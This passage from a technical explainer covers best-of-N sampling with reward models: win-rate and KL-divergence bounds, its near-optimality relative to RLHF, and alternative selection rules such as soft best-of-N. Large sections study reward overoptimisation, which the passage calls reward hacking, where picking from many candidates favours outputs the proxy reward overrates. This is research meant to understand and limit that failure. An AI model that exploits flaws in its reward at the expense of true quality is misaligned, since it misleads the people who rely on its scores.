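Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula gives an upper bound when ties are possible. Ties are unavoidable in principle, because the opponent may be the same output as the winner. In the three-output example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 77.3%, below the formula's 80%. As $N$ grows, the win rate approaches 90%, because the opponent is also C a fifth of the time and half of those ties count as losses.

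This win rate uses the same reward that chose the winner, and other judges may prefer the chosen answer much less often. For the best of 64 answers, the formula gives 98.5%, but in the WebGPT experiment, human judges preferred the best of 64 to a single answer only 68% of the time.

### How far the distribution moves

The usual measure of how far selection has moved the output distribution is the KL divergence:

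$$D_N = \sum_y p_N(y) \log \frac{p_N(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Developers watch it because they expect that if a model stays close to the original, it will keep most of its other abilities.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers a rough way to think about its size. Best-of-N is somewhat like sampling from the top $1/N$ of the generator's outputs, which would give a divergence of $\log N$. The exact value is slightly lower if no single output has a noticeable probability. The percentile $u$ of an ordinary sample is then uniform, while the winner's percentile has density $N u^{N-1}$, so

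$$D_N = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues proved in their ICML 2025 paper, though researchers had treated it as exact for years. In the line picture, the formula measures how far the rightmost point has moved, but the user sees only which output's stretch the point landed in. Seeing only the stretch discards information, which can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions.

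The counterexample has two outputs, each with probability one half. The argmax selects the worse output only if all $N$ candidates are that output, which has probability $2^{-N}$. As $N$ grows, the probability of selecting the better output approaches 1, twice its original value, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit. The win rate never exceeds 75%, because the better output ties with half of its opponents.

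| N | KL bound (nats) | KL, two outputs | Win-rate bound | Win rate, two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 94.1% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.693 | 99.9% | 75.0% |

The bound is usually close for long, open-ended answers. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is 0.002 nats for 1,000 candidates and a $\delta$ of one in a billion. The bound can be loose when an input has a few likely answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", it was already well above their tighter bound at about 20 candidates.

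They also propose an estimate that needs only $\varepsilon$, the generator's probability of the output that won. Writing $s = (1-\varepsilon)^N$ for the chance that this output is missing from a fresh list, it is

$$\hat{D}_N = s\left[\log N + (N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{N-1}{N}\right] + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}$$

In the two-output case with four candidates, this estimate is 0.50, much closer to the true divergence of 0.459 than the formula's 0.636. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this. The estimate can vary a lot between runs when a rare, high-scoring output is among the candidates in only some of them.

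Published comparisons that used the formula overstated how far best-of-N had moved from the generator for the reward it gained. Its true trade-off between reward and distance from the generator is therefore at least as good as they showed.

Even the upper bound grows slowly. OpenAI calculates that moving 10 nats from the generator would take about 60,000 candidates.

### How fast the best score grows

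If scores have cumulative distribution $G$, the best of $N$ falls below $s$ with probability $G(s)^N$. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this fact to criticise model developers who report only their best result. It shows that the expected maximum exceeds the average whenever scores vary, so best-of-N raises the expected score even if the variation is pure noise.

How much it rises depends on the upper tail. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best score is $\mu + \sigma m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws $z_1, \dots, z_N$. There is no simple formula for $m_N$, but *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* gives a short proof of an upper bound. For any $t > 0$,

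$$e^{t m_N} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max_i z_i}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t z_i}\right] = N e^{t^2/2}$$

The first step uses the convexity of the exponential function, and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all terms. Taking logarithms gives $m_N \le (\log N)/t + t/2$. The best choice is $t = \sqrt{2 \log N}$, which yields

$$m_N \le \sqrt{2 \log N}$$

The true value approaches this bound in relative terms as $N$ grows, though slowly. A tighter limit comes from the KL divergence. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), the gain in expected reward can't exceed the order of the square root of the divergence. For normal scores, the most that any method can gain at divergence $D$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. In units of $\sigma$, the numbers are:

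| N | Expected gain from best-of-N | Most any method could gain at the same KL | $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |

Going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations to the gain. Adding a further 1.48 requires going from 16 candidates to 1,000. As a rule of thumb, doubling the gain requires raising $N$ to the fourth power.

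All of this concerns the score the system selects on. The true reward may grow more slowly, or start to fall when $N$ is large.

### Why best-of-N is close to the best trade-off

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

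Here $\pi$ is the new distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution reweights the generator's outputs exponentially:

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

No distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher expected reward than this solution. For normally distributed scores, it achieves the maximum gain shown in the table, so best-of-N gets 91% of its gain at $N = 4$ and 94% at $N = 1{,}000$.

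The weights in this solution depend on the reward's actual values, so squaring a positive reward would change the result. Gui and colleagues argue that for rewards learned from comparisons the values mean little, and that the sensible goal is a high win rate. The percentile $F(y)$ then takes the place of the reward, and the best possible distribution at any given divergence is

$$\pi_c(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{c F(y)}$$

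for some constant $c > 0$. When individual outputs are rare, its win rate and divergence depend only on $c$:

$$W = \frac{(c-1)e^c + 1}{c\,(e^c - 1)}, \qquad D = cW - \log\frac{e^c - 1}{c}$$

Best-of-N's win rate is within one percentage point of this optimum for every $N$. The gap is widest at $N = 2$, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum at the same divergence wins 67.6%. At $N = 4$ the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at $N = 16$ they differ by about 0.01 percentage points.

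The best-of-N weight $N F(y)^{N-1}$ equals $N e^{(N-1)\log F(y)}$, so best-of-N is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with reward $\log F(y)$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. With more than a few candidates, nearly all winners come from near the top of the ranking, where $\log F$ is almost equal to $F - 1$. The constant −1 doesn't affect the solution, so best-of-N is close to the solution with $F$ as the reward.

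A similar trade-off doesn't mean a similar distribution when there are only a few outputs. In the example with A, B and C, with half of each tie counted in the percentiles, the optimum at the same divergence as best-of-4 looks like this:

| Distribution | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Best-of-4 | 6.3% | 34.7% | 59.0% | 0.56 | 77.3% |
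| Optimum | 7.9% | 29.7% | 62.3% | 0.56 | 77.4% |

Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-output example of their own.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution and gets a trade-off almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Gui and colleagues report that earlier work by Joy Qiping Yang and others found that best-of-N and the optimum become equivalent for very long outputs. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies this limit for generators in which each token depends on earlier ones.

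Near-optimal here means that best-of-N gets a high win rate for a given KL divergence, not for a given amount of computation. Stopping at the first candidate above the 95.5th percentile, as in the earlier example, gives the same win rate as best-of-44 with half as many candidates on average, though at a divergence of 3.1 nats instead of 2.8. Beirami and colleagues compare the two rules in general and conclude that the threshold rule raises reward more with a fixed amount of computation.

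KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned models with several methods and saw large differences in answer length that the estimated divergence did not reflect. Some models with high win rates wrote answers nearly twice as long as before fine-tuning.

These results also treat the reward as the truth. Sriraman and Block allow it to be wrong, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average disagreement between proxy and true reward on pairs of ordinary samples. They compare best-of-N's win rate, now judged by the true reward, with that of any target distribution. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

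$$N \varepsilon \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \mathcal{E}_{M}, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The first term grows with $N$, because selection can make an output up to $N$ times as likely, including outputs that the proxy misjudges. The second term is the part of the target distribution's probability that exceeds $M$ times the generator's probability, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. When $N$ is tuned to balance the two terms, best-of-N has a worst-case guarantee within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any rule that samples from the generator and scores the results. It loses that guarantee if $N$ is set too high.

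### Measuring the whole curve from one pool

Tuning $N$ requires knowing how true quality changes with it. Running best-of-$N$ many times for each $N$ and averaging the results takes a huge number of samples. OpenAI describes a method from the WebGPT paper that needs fewer samples because it reuses one fixed pool for every $N$.

Draw $M$ outputs for one input, with $M$ at least as large as the largest $N$ of interest, and sort them by proxy reward from worst to best. Now consider every possible subset of $N$ outputs. The $i$-th output is the best in a subset if the other $N - 1$ members all come from the $i - 1$ outputs below it, which is true of $\binom{i-1}{N-1}$ subsets out of $\binom{M}{N}$. If $q_i$ is the true quality of the $i$-th output, the average over all subsets is

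$$\hat{Q}(N) = \sum_{i=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\, q_i$$

Suppose a pool of five outputs, sorted by proxy reward, has true qualities of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 4. The proxy's favorite is mediocre. The weights and estimates are:

| N | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy reward | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.7 |
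| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 |

The five outputs give a curve over $N$, which peaks at $N = 2$ in this example. Replacing the $q_i$ with the proxy scores gives the corresponding curve for the proxy, which never falls as $N$ increases.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools equals the true expected quality of best-of-N. *OrderGrad* (2026) includes a proof. If the pool consists of independent samples, a randomly chosen subset of $N$ has the same distribution as $N$ fresh samples, so the estimate from a single subset is unbiased. Averaging over all subsets keeps it unbiased and reduces the random error.

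The win-rate formula provides a check. Jacobson and colleagues give the $k$-th of $M$ sorted outputs a percentile of $k/(M+1)$, and show that without ties the weighted average percentile is exactly $N/(N+1)$ for any pool size. In the pool of five with $N = 2$, the winner's average position is 4, so its average percentile is $4/6 = 2/3$.

A small pool still gives unreliable estimates for large $N$. The top output has weight $N/M$, so when $N$ is half the pool size, one output determines half the estimate. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, which gives the top response a weight of 8% at $N = 1{,}000$. The points on the curve also share the same samples, so their errors tend to be correlated, and the highest point will on average look somewhat better than it really is.

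The method also applies outside text generation. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) examines the same counting of subsets as a way to estimate the best result from a search over training settings. It also considers biased estimators, because accepting a little bias can reduce the overall error.

A language model acting as judge may give the same answer a different score each time, and the winner is often a candidate whose scores happened to be too high. Evaluating the winner with those same scores overstates its quality. Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that if each candidate in a pool has $K$ independent scores, the data can give an unbiased estimate of quality for a system that selects on $J$ scores per candidate only if $J$ is smaller than $K$. With four scores per candidate, a developer can select on three and evaluate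 on the fourth. To evaluate selection on all four, the developer needs one new score for the winner.

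## When the highest-scoring candidate is worse

Because the argmax favors candidates that the reward model overrates, the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. The winner is usually still better than a single random sample, but adding candidates sometimes makes the result worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking, and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Whether it happens depends mainly on the reward model's errors on the highest-scoring outputs.

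### Independent noise slows the gain

Suppose the proxy reward $r$ is the true reward $q$ plus noise $e$ that has nothing to do with quality. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of an output that scores $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\,\big(r - \mathbb{E}[q] - \mathbb{E}[e]\big)$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and show that it also holds approximately when the noise is not normal but stays within narrow limits. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a candidate that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average.

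The same fraction applies to best-of-N. With $m_N$ for the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the proxy reward rises by $m_N$ times its own standard deviation. Multiplying by the fraction gives the gain in true reward:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}}\; m_N = \rho\, \sigma_q\, m_N$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $\rho$ its correlation with the proxy. With both variances equal to 1, the gains are:

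| N | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Gain with a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The last column is the oracle ceiling, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives while arguing for a more pessimistic selection rule. In this example, the noisy reward needs about 100 candidates to match the gain from a perfect reward with 16. $m_N$ still rises with $N$, roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$, so when the noise is normally distributed, adding candidates gives diminishing returns but never a decline.

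### Errors that make the true reward fall

A more general model drops the assumption of normal noise. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of outputs at percentile $u$ of the proxy reward. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that best-of-N depends on the reward model only through this curve. Since the winner's percentile has density $N u^{N-1}$, its expected true reward is

$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

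As $N$ grows, the density concentrates near $u = 1$, so $V_N$ depends increasingly on the top of the ranking. $V_N$ keeps rising if $Q$ increases over the whole range, but eventually falls if $Q$ drops near the top.

A small flaw is enough. Suppose a reward model ranks outputs perfectly except for 1% of them, which are worthless but get the highest scores of all. Let the true quality of every other output equal its percentile, so that $Q(u) = u$ up to 0.99 and 0 above it. Then

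$$V_N = \frac{N}{N+1}\, 0.99^{\,N+1}$$

Expected quality rises from 0.49 with one candidate to 0.81 with ten. It then falls to 0.36 with 100 candidates and to practically zero with 1,000, even though this reward model would rank 98% of random pairs correctly.

Such flaws are plausible because selection favors outputs unlike the ordinary ones that reward models learn from. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn to reward length itself. This works for answers of normal length, but a large $N$ will produce some answers so long that the rule no longer holds. A milder problem could arise if informative answers merely tend to be long. Selecting for length will then find long answers that are no more informative, which wastes candidates without making the result worse.

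A decline can also come from errors that are unrelated to quality but heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small and a few are enormous. As a rough example, suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model scores 99% of outputs exactly right. The other 1% get a random error with a standard deviation of 100, as often negative as positive. The expected gain in true reward is about 1.5 with 10 candidates and peaks at about 1.8 with around 40. With 1,000, the gain is close to zero because the list almost always contains an output with a huge positive error, which is selected even though its quality is only average.

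Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, credit Kwa and colleagues (2024) with the argument that such errors dominate among high-scoring outputs and that a KL divergence penalty does not remove them. Still, errors that are independent of quality can at most erase the gain over a single sample, because a higher true reward never hurts a candidate's chance of winning. Best-of-N does worse than a single sample only if the errors favor bad outputs.

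### Measuring the rise and fall

Nobody can afford human ratings for the thousands of candidates that such a study needs, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for people. They ran the experiment as follows:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true reward.
2. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote answers to a wide range of instructions.
3. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better.
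4. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
5. Each proxy picked the best of $N$ new answers, and the gold model scored the picks.

The gold score first rose with $N$ and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, Gao and colleagues fitted the change in gold score with

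$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

They chose this form from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it by going up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well. The curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The gain is 1.25 at the peak, compared with 0.99 for 16 candidates and 1.16 for 60,000. With these values, sampling far more candidates than the peak requires wastes a lot of computation but reduces quality only slightly. A larger $\beta$ would lower the peak and move it to a smaller $N$. At $\beta = 0.4$, the best $N$ is only about 12, and the gain is negative by 60,000 candidates.

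The two terms roughly match the two kinds of error. If the noise is normally distributed, the true reward grows in proportion to $m_N$, which is nearly proportional to $d$. Noise alone would therefore give a nearly straight line, with a slope $\alpha$ smaller than that of the proxy's own score. The $\beta$ term bends the line downward, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their results, $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, and they interpret this as evidence that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

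More training data also raised gold scores and reduced their decline, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. A bigger generator didn't make overoptimisation worse. The gold score improved less with a 6-billion-parameter generator because it started higher, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

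The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the gold model, not the additional gap between a reward model's training labels and what people want. The gold model and the proxies also belonged to the same model family, and the gold model's labels contained no random mistakes, so human judgements could give different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gao and colleagues did see similar-looking curves with WebGPT's question-answering task, and a rise and fall when they trained the generator on the proxy by reinforcement learning.

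### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They say that the achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that selection may use. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, further selection stops paying off early. With plenty of them, the limit is the amount of selection.

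The formula comes from a simplified model in which outputs have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each output is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, which captures how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. No method can then gain more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ is the usual limit on what any method can gain at a given KL divergence. The part with $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Choosing any other output gains nothing on average, because the data contain no information about it. A method can therefore at best find the top one of about $2pM$ outputs, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$.

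Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs and rank them by comparing every pair, which uses all $M$ comparisons. Since the logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is half that of $2M$, the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$ when $M$ and $K$ are large. Random mistakes in the labels change the constants in these results but not their form.

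They conclude that $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-N, where $K$ is about $\log N - 1$, ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many candidates. That may be optimistic, because in their construction the useful number of candidates grows only with $\sqrt{M}$. The formula also describes a ceiling that levels off and doesn't predict how fast a real reward model's choices get worse beyond that point.

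To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer and larger models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each, and $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. A 4-billion-parameter generator wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts. For each proxy, they found the $N$ at which its picks had the highest true reward and recorded the gain at that $N$.

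A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak gains for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest, a line in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and one in $M$ explained 57.1%, so the returns on extra data clearly diminish. The exact form is less certain, because a line in $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when random mistakes had changed a third of the labels. But statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies when the labels were error-free.

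Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so $M$ could only grow by adding prompts. The results therefore measure the value of adding comparisons on new prompts, and extra comparisons on the same prompts might help less. Returns diminish steeply in either case, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

### Right and wrong answers in competition

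A decline has a more concrete explanation when answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-N then returns a right answer only if the highest-scoring right answer on the list scores above every wrong one. Yano and colleagues therefore treat the selection as a competition between the upper tails of two score distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong answers.

With two candidates, only average comparisons matter. Let $p$ be the chance that a sample is right and $a$ the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. The system succeeds if both candidates are right, or if one is right and scores higher:

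$$S_2 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a$$

This is greater than $p$ exactly when $a$ is above one half. With very many candidates, averages matter much less than extremes. If scores are normal, the maximum of $N$ scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$, so the group with the larger standard deviation $\sigma$ eventually wins, even if its mean $\mu$ is lower. This leads to four possible patterns:

| Higher average score | Wider spread | Effect of a second candidate | Accuracy with very many candidates |
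|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Helps | Approaches 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Hurts | Approaches 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Helps | Approaches 0% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Hurts | Approaches 0% |

The third row describes overoptimisation. A system in the second row would look bad in a test with few candidates and good in one with many. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average eventually supplies the highest-scoring candidate as the number of candidates grows. The same reasoning works for other distributions, and it qualifies the warning about heavy tails, because a heavy tail does no harm if it belongs to the right answers.

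In the third row, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when $\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2 \log N} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2 \log N}$, with $c$ for correct and $w$ for wrong. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N^* = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

This is a rough guide to where accuracy turns down and not the exact best $N$. It leaves out $p$, for example.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator, covering school and competition maths, formal proofs and programming. In 71% of cases, they found the pattern that leads to a decline, in which right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, right answers averaged −2.8 and wrong ones −4.0 under a reward model called RAMO, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.18. The formula then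 gives an $N^*$ of about 20. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, $N^*$ is nearly 300 on the same answers. With that model on harder problems and a weaker generator, it is more than $10^{20}$, because the two spreads are almost equal. So even where the pattern holds, a decline may never happen in practice. These figures are also for whole sets of problems, and each problem has its own $N^*$.

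Even when right answers win in the end, an imperfect reward gets there slowly. An oracle's error falls exponentially with $N$. With normal scores, the best right answer is about $\sigma_c\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above its mean. A single wrong answer beats that with a probability of roughly $N^{-(\sigma_c/\sigma_w)^2}$, and the number of wrong answers is proportional to $N$. Leaving out slower-changing factors, the error therefore falls like

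$$N^{\,1 - (\sigma_c/\sigma_w)^2}$$

If the rewards of right answers have a spread 1.2 times as wide as those of wrong answers, halving the error rate of the argmax rule takes nearly five times as many candidates. If each candidate has a probability $p = 0.1$ of being right, an oracle that picks a right answer whenever there is one would halve its error rate with seven more candidates.

The theory also suggests a way to stop before the decline. A live system doesn't know which answers are right, so Yano and colleagues estimate the two groups from the scores alone:

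1. After at least 32 candidates, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores.
2. Assume that the group with the higher mean contains the right answers.
3. If the lower group has the wider spread, compute $N^*$ from the fitted values.
4. Stop if the list is already at least $N^*$ long, and return the highest-scoring candidate so far. Otherwise continue, up to a fixed limit.

The table shows the percentage of right answers with 32 candidates, with 8,192, and with the stopping rule under a limit of 8,192. The second group of columns covers only the problems where accuracy eventually fell:

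| Reward model | All: 32 | All: 8,192 | All: stopping | Falling: 32 | Falling: 8,192 | Falling: stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion | 32.6 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Skywork-V2, 4 billion | 33.1 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion | 33.5 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1 RB2, 8 billion | 31.5 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

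Average accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 candidates for all four reward models, but it fell sharply on some problems. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy on those problems stayed at about 16% up to 512 candidates and then fell to 5%. Yano and colleagues chose these problems because accuracy fell on them, so the size of the fall doesn't show how common such falls are.

The stopping rule recovered only part of the loss. It mainly saved computation, generating 21% to 32% fewer candidates with almost no change in overall accuracy. With the same computation, it did about as well as or better than five versions of an earlier stopping rule by Kalayci and colleagues (2025), especially with long lists.

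The second step assumes that the group with the higher average score is the right answers, but wrong answers had the higher average in 11% of cases. The rule usually doesn't trigger in these cases, because the group it mistakes for the right answers also has the wider spread. It can do harm when the right answers have the lower average and the wider spread, because it may stop before accuracy recovers, but this happened in only 1.4% of cases. The assumption that scores are normally distributed is weaker. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model on competition maths, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the sets of right-answer scores and only 23% of the sets of wrong-answer scores. A poor fit matters most in the far tails, and $N^*$ depends on them.

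### Do benchmark scores predict reranking quality?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. Perfect pairwise accuracy would guarantee perfect reranking, but real models fall well short of it. The best evidence that benchmark scores are still useful comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, maths and safety. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

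Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from one 8-billion-parameter generator, on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and following instructions. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its choices. The correlation was lower on a test of following precise instructions and on one of factual questions. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation more likely. A developer choosing between two of the best models would learn less from their scores.

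The benchmark also has to match the task. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions about ten cultures, written in those cultures' own languages. They then used 20 reward models to select among 16 answers on other tests of cultural knowledge. The models' rankings on the new benchmark agreed well with the quality of the answers they selected, while their rankings on a translated general-purpose benchmark agreed only weakly.

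Even a benchmark designed to test reward models on individual users' preferences may predict best-of-N results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between its ranking of reward models and their best-of-N results, compared with 0.09 for two alternatives. All of its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they come from only six reward models. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

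More fundamentally, a benchmark measures accuracy across a whole range of outputs, while best-of-N depends on accuracy at the top of the list. The imaginary reward model that got 98% of pairs right and still chose worthless outputs is an extreme case. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder, real case. Annotators judged whether images matched their prompts, with 50 images for each of 100 varied prompts. Overall, the reward model ImageReward was slightly better than PickScore at ranking matching images above non-matching ones (0.761 against 0.747, where 0.5 is chance). Among each model's five highest-scoring images, PickScore was better, with an average precision of 0.779 against 0.755.

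Declines have occurred even with reward models that score well on benchmarks. Yano and colleagues took their reward models from the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking, where the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model had scored 78.4 out of 100. An older model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 73.1, which was also among the best. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) used this older model to choose among solutions to MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and its choices got markedly worse as the number of candidates grew. The paper's own reward model, which writes out its reasons before judging, held up on the same test. In one translation example, reranking by a single metric lowered human ratings.

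This is partly because benchmarks use short lists. RewardBench 2 uses lists of four answers, and Malik and colleagues tested reranking with 16. A flaw that affects one output in 1,000 would appear in fewer than 2% of lists of 16, but in 63% of lists of 1,000. A developer who plans to use long lists therefore needs to test the reward model on equally long lists from the same generator, using an independent measure of quality.

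## Selection rules that allow for errors in the reward

The plain argmax rule selects the sequence with the highest score, as if that score were correct. On a long list, the highest score is often wrong. Other selection rules limit the damage from wrong scores but lose some of the gain from correct ones.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. After scoring the $N$ candidates, the system draws candidate $i$ with probability

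$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ applies to the rewards and is separate from the temperature used for sampling tokens. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the rule becomes the argmax. At a very high $\tau$, every candidate is equally likely to be selected, which is equivalent to taking a single sample from the generator.

The four translations of "Il m'a posé un lapin" had rewards of 0.22, 0.91, 0.18 and 0.74. With $\tau = 0.1$, "He stood me up" has an 84% chance of being selected and "He did not come to our meeting" has a 15% chance. With $\tau = 0.5$, their chances are 46% and 32%, and the two translations that mention a rabbit share the other 22%.

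The rule takes no more compute than best-of-N. Adding a constant to every score for an input still has no effect, but the scale of the reward now matters, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\tau$. Developers therefore usually standardise the scores or convert them to percentiles before applying the rule.

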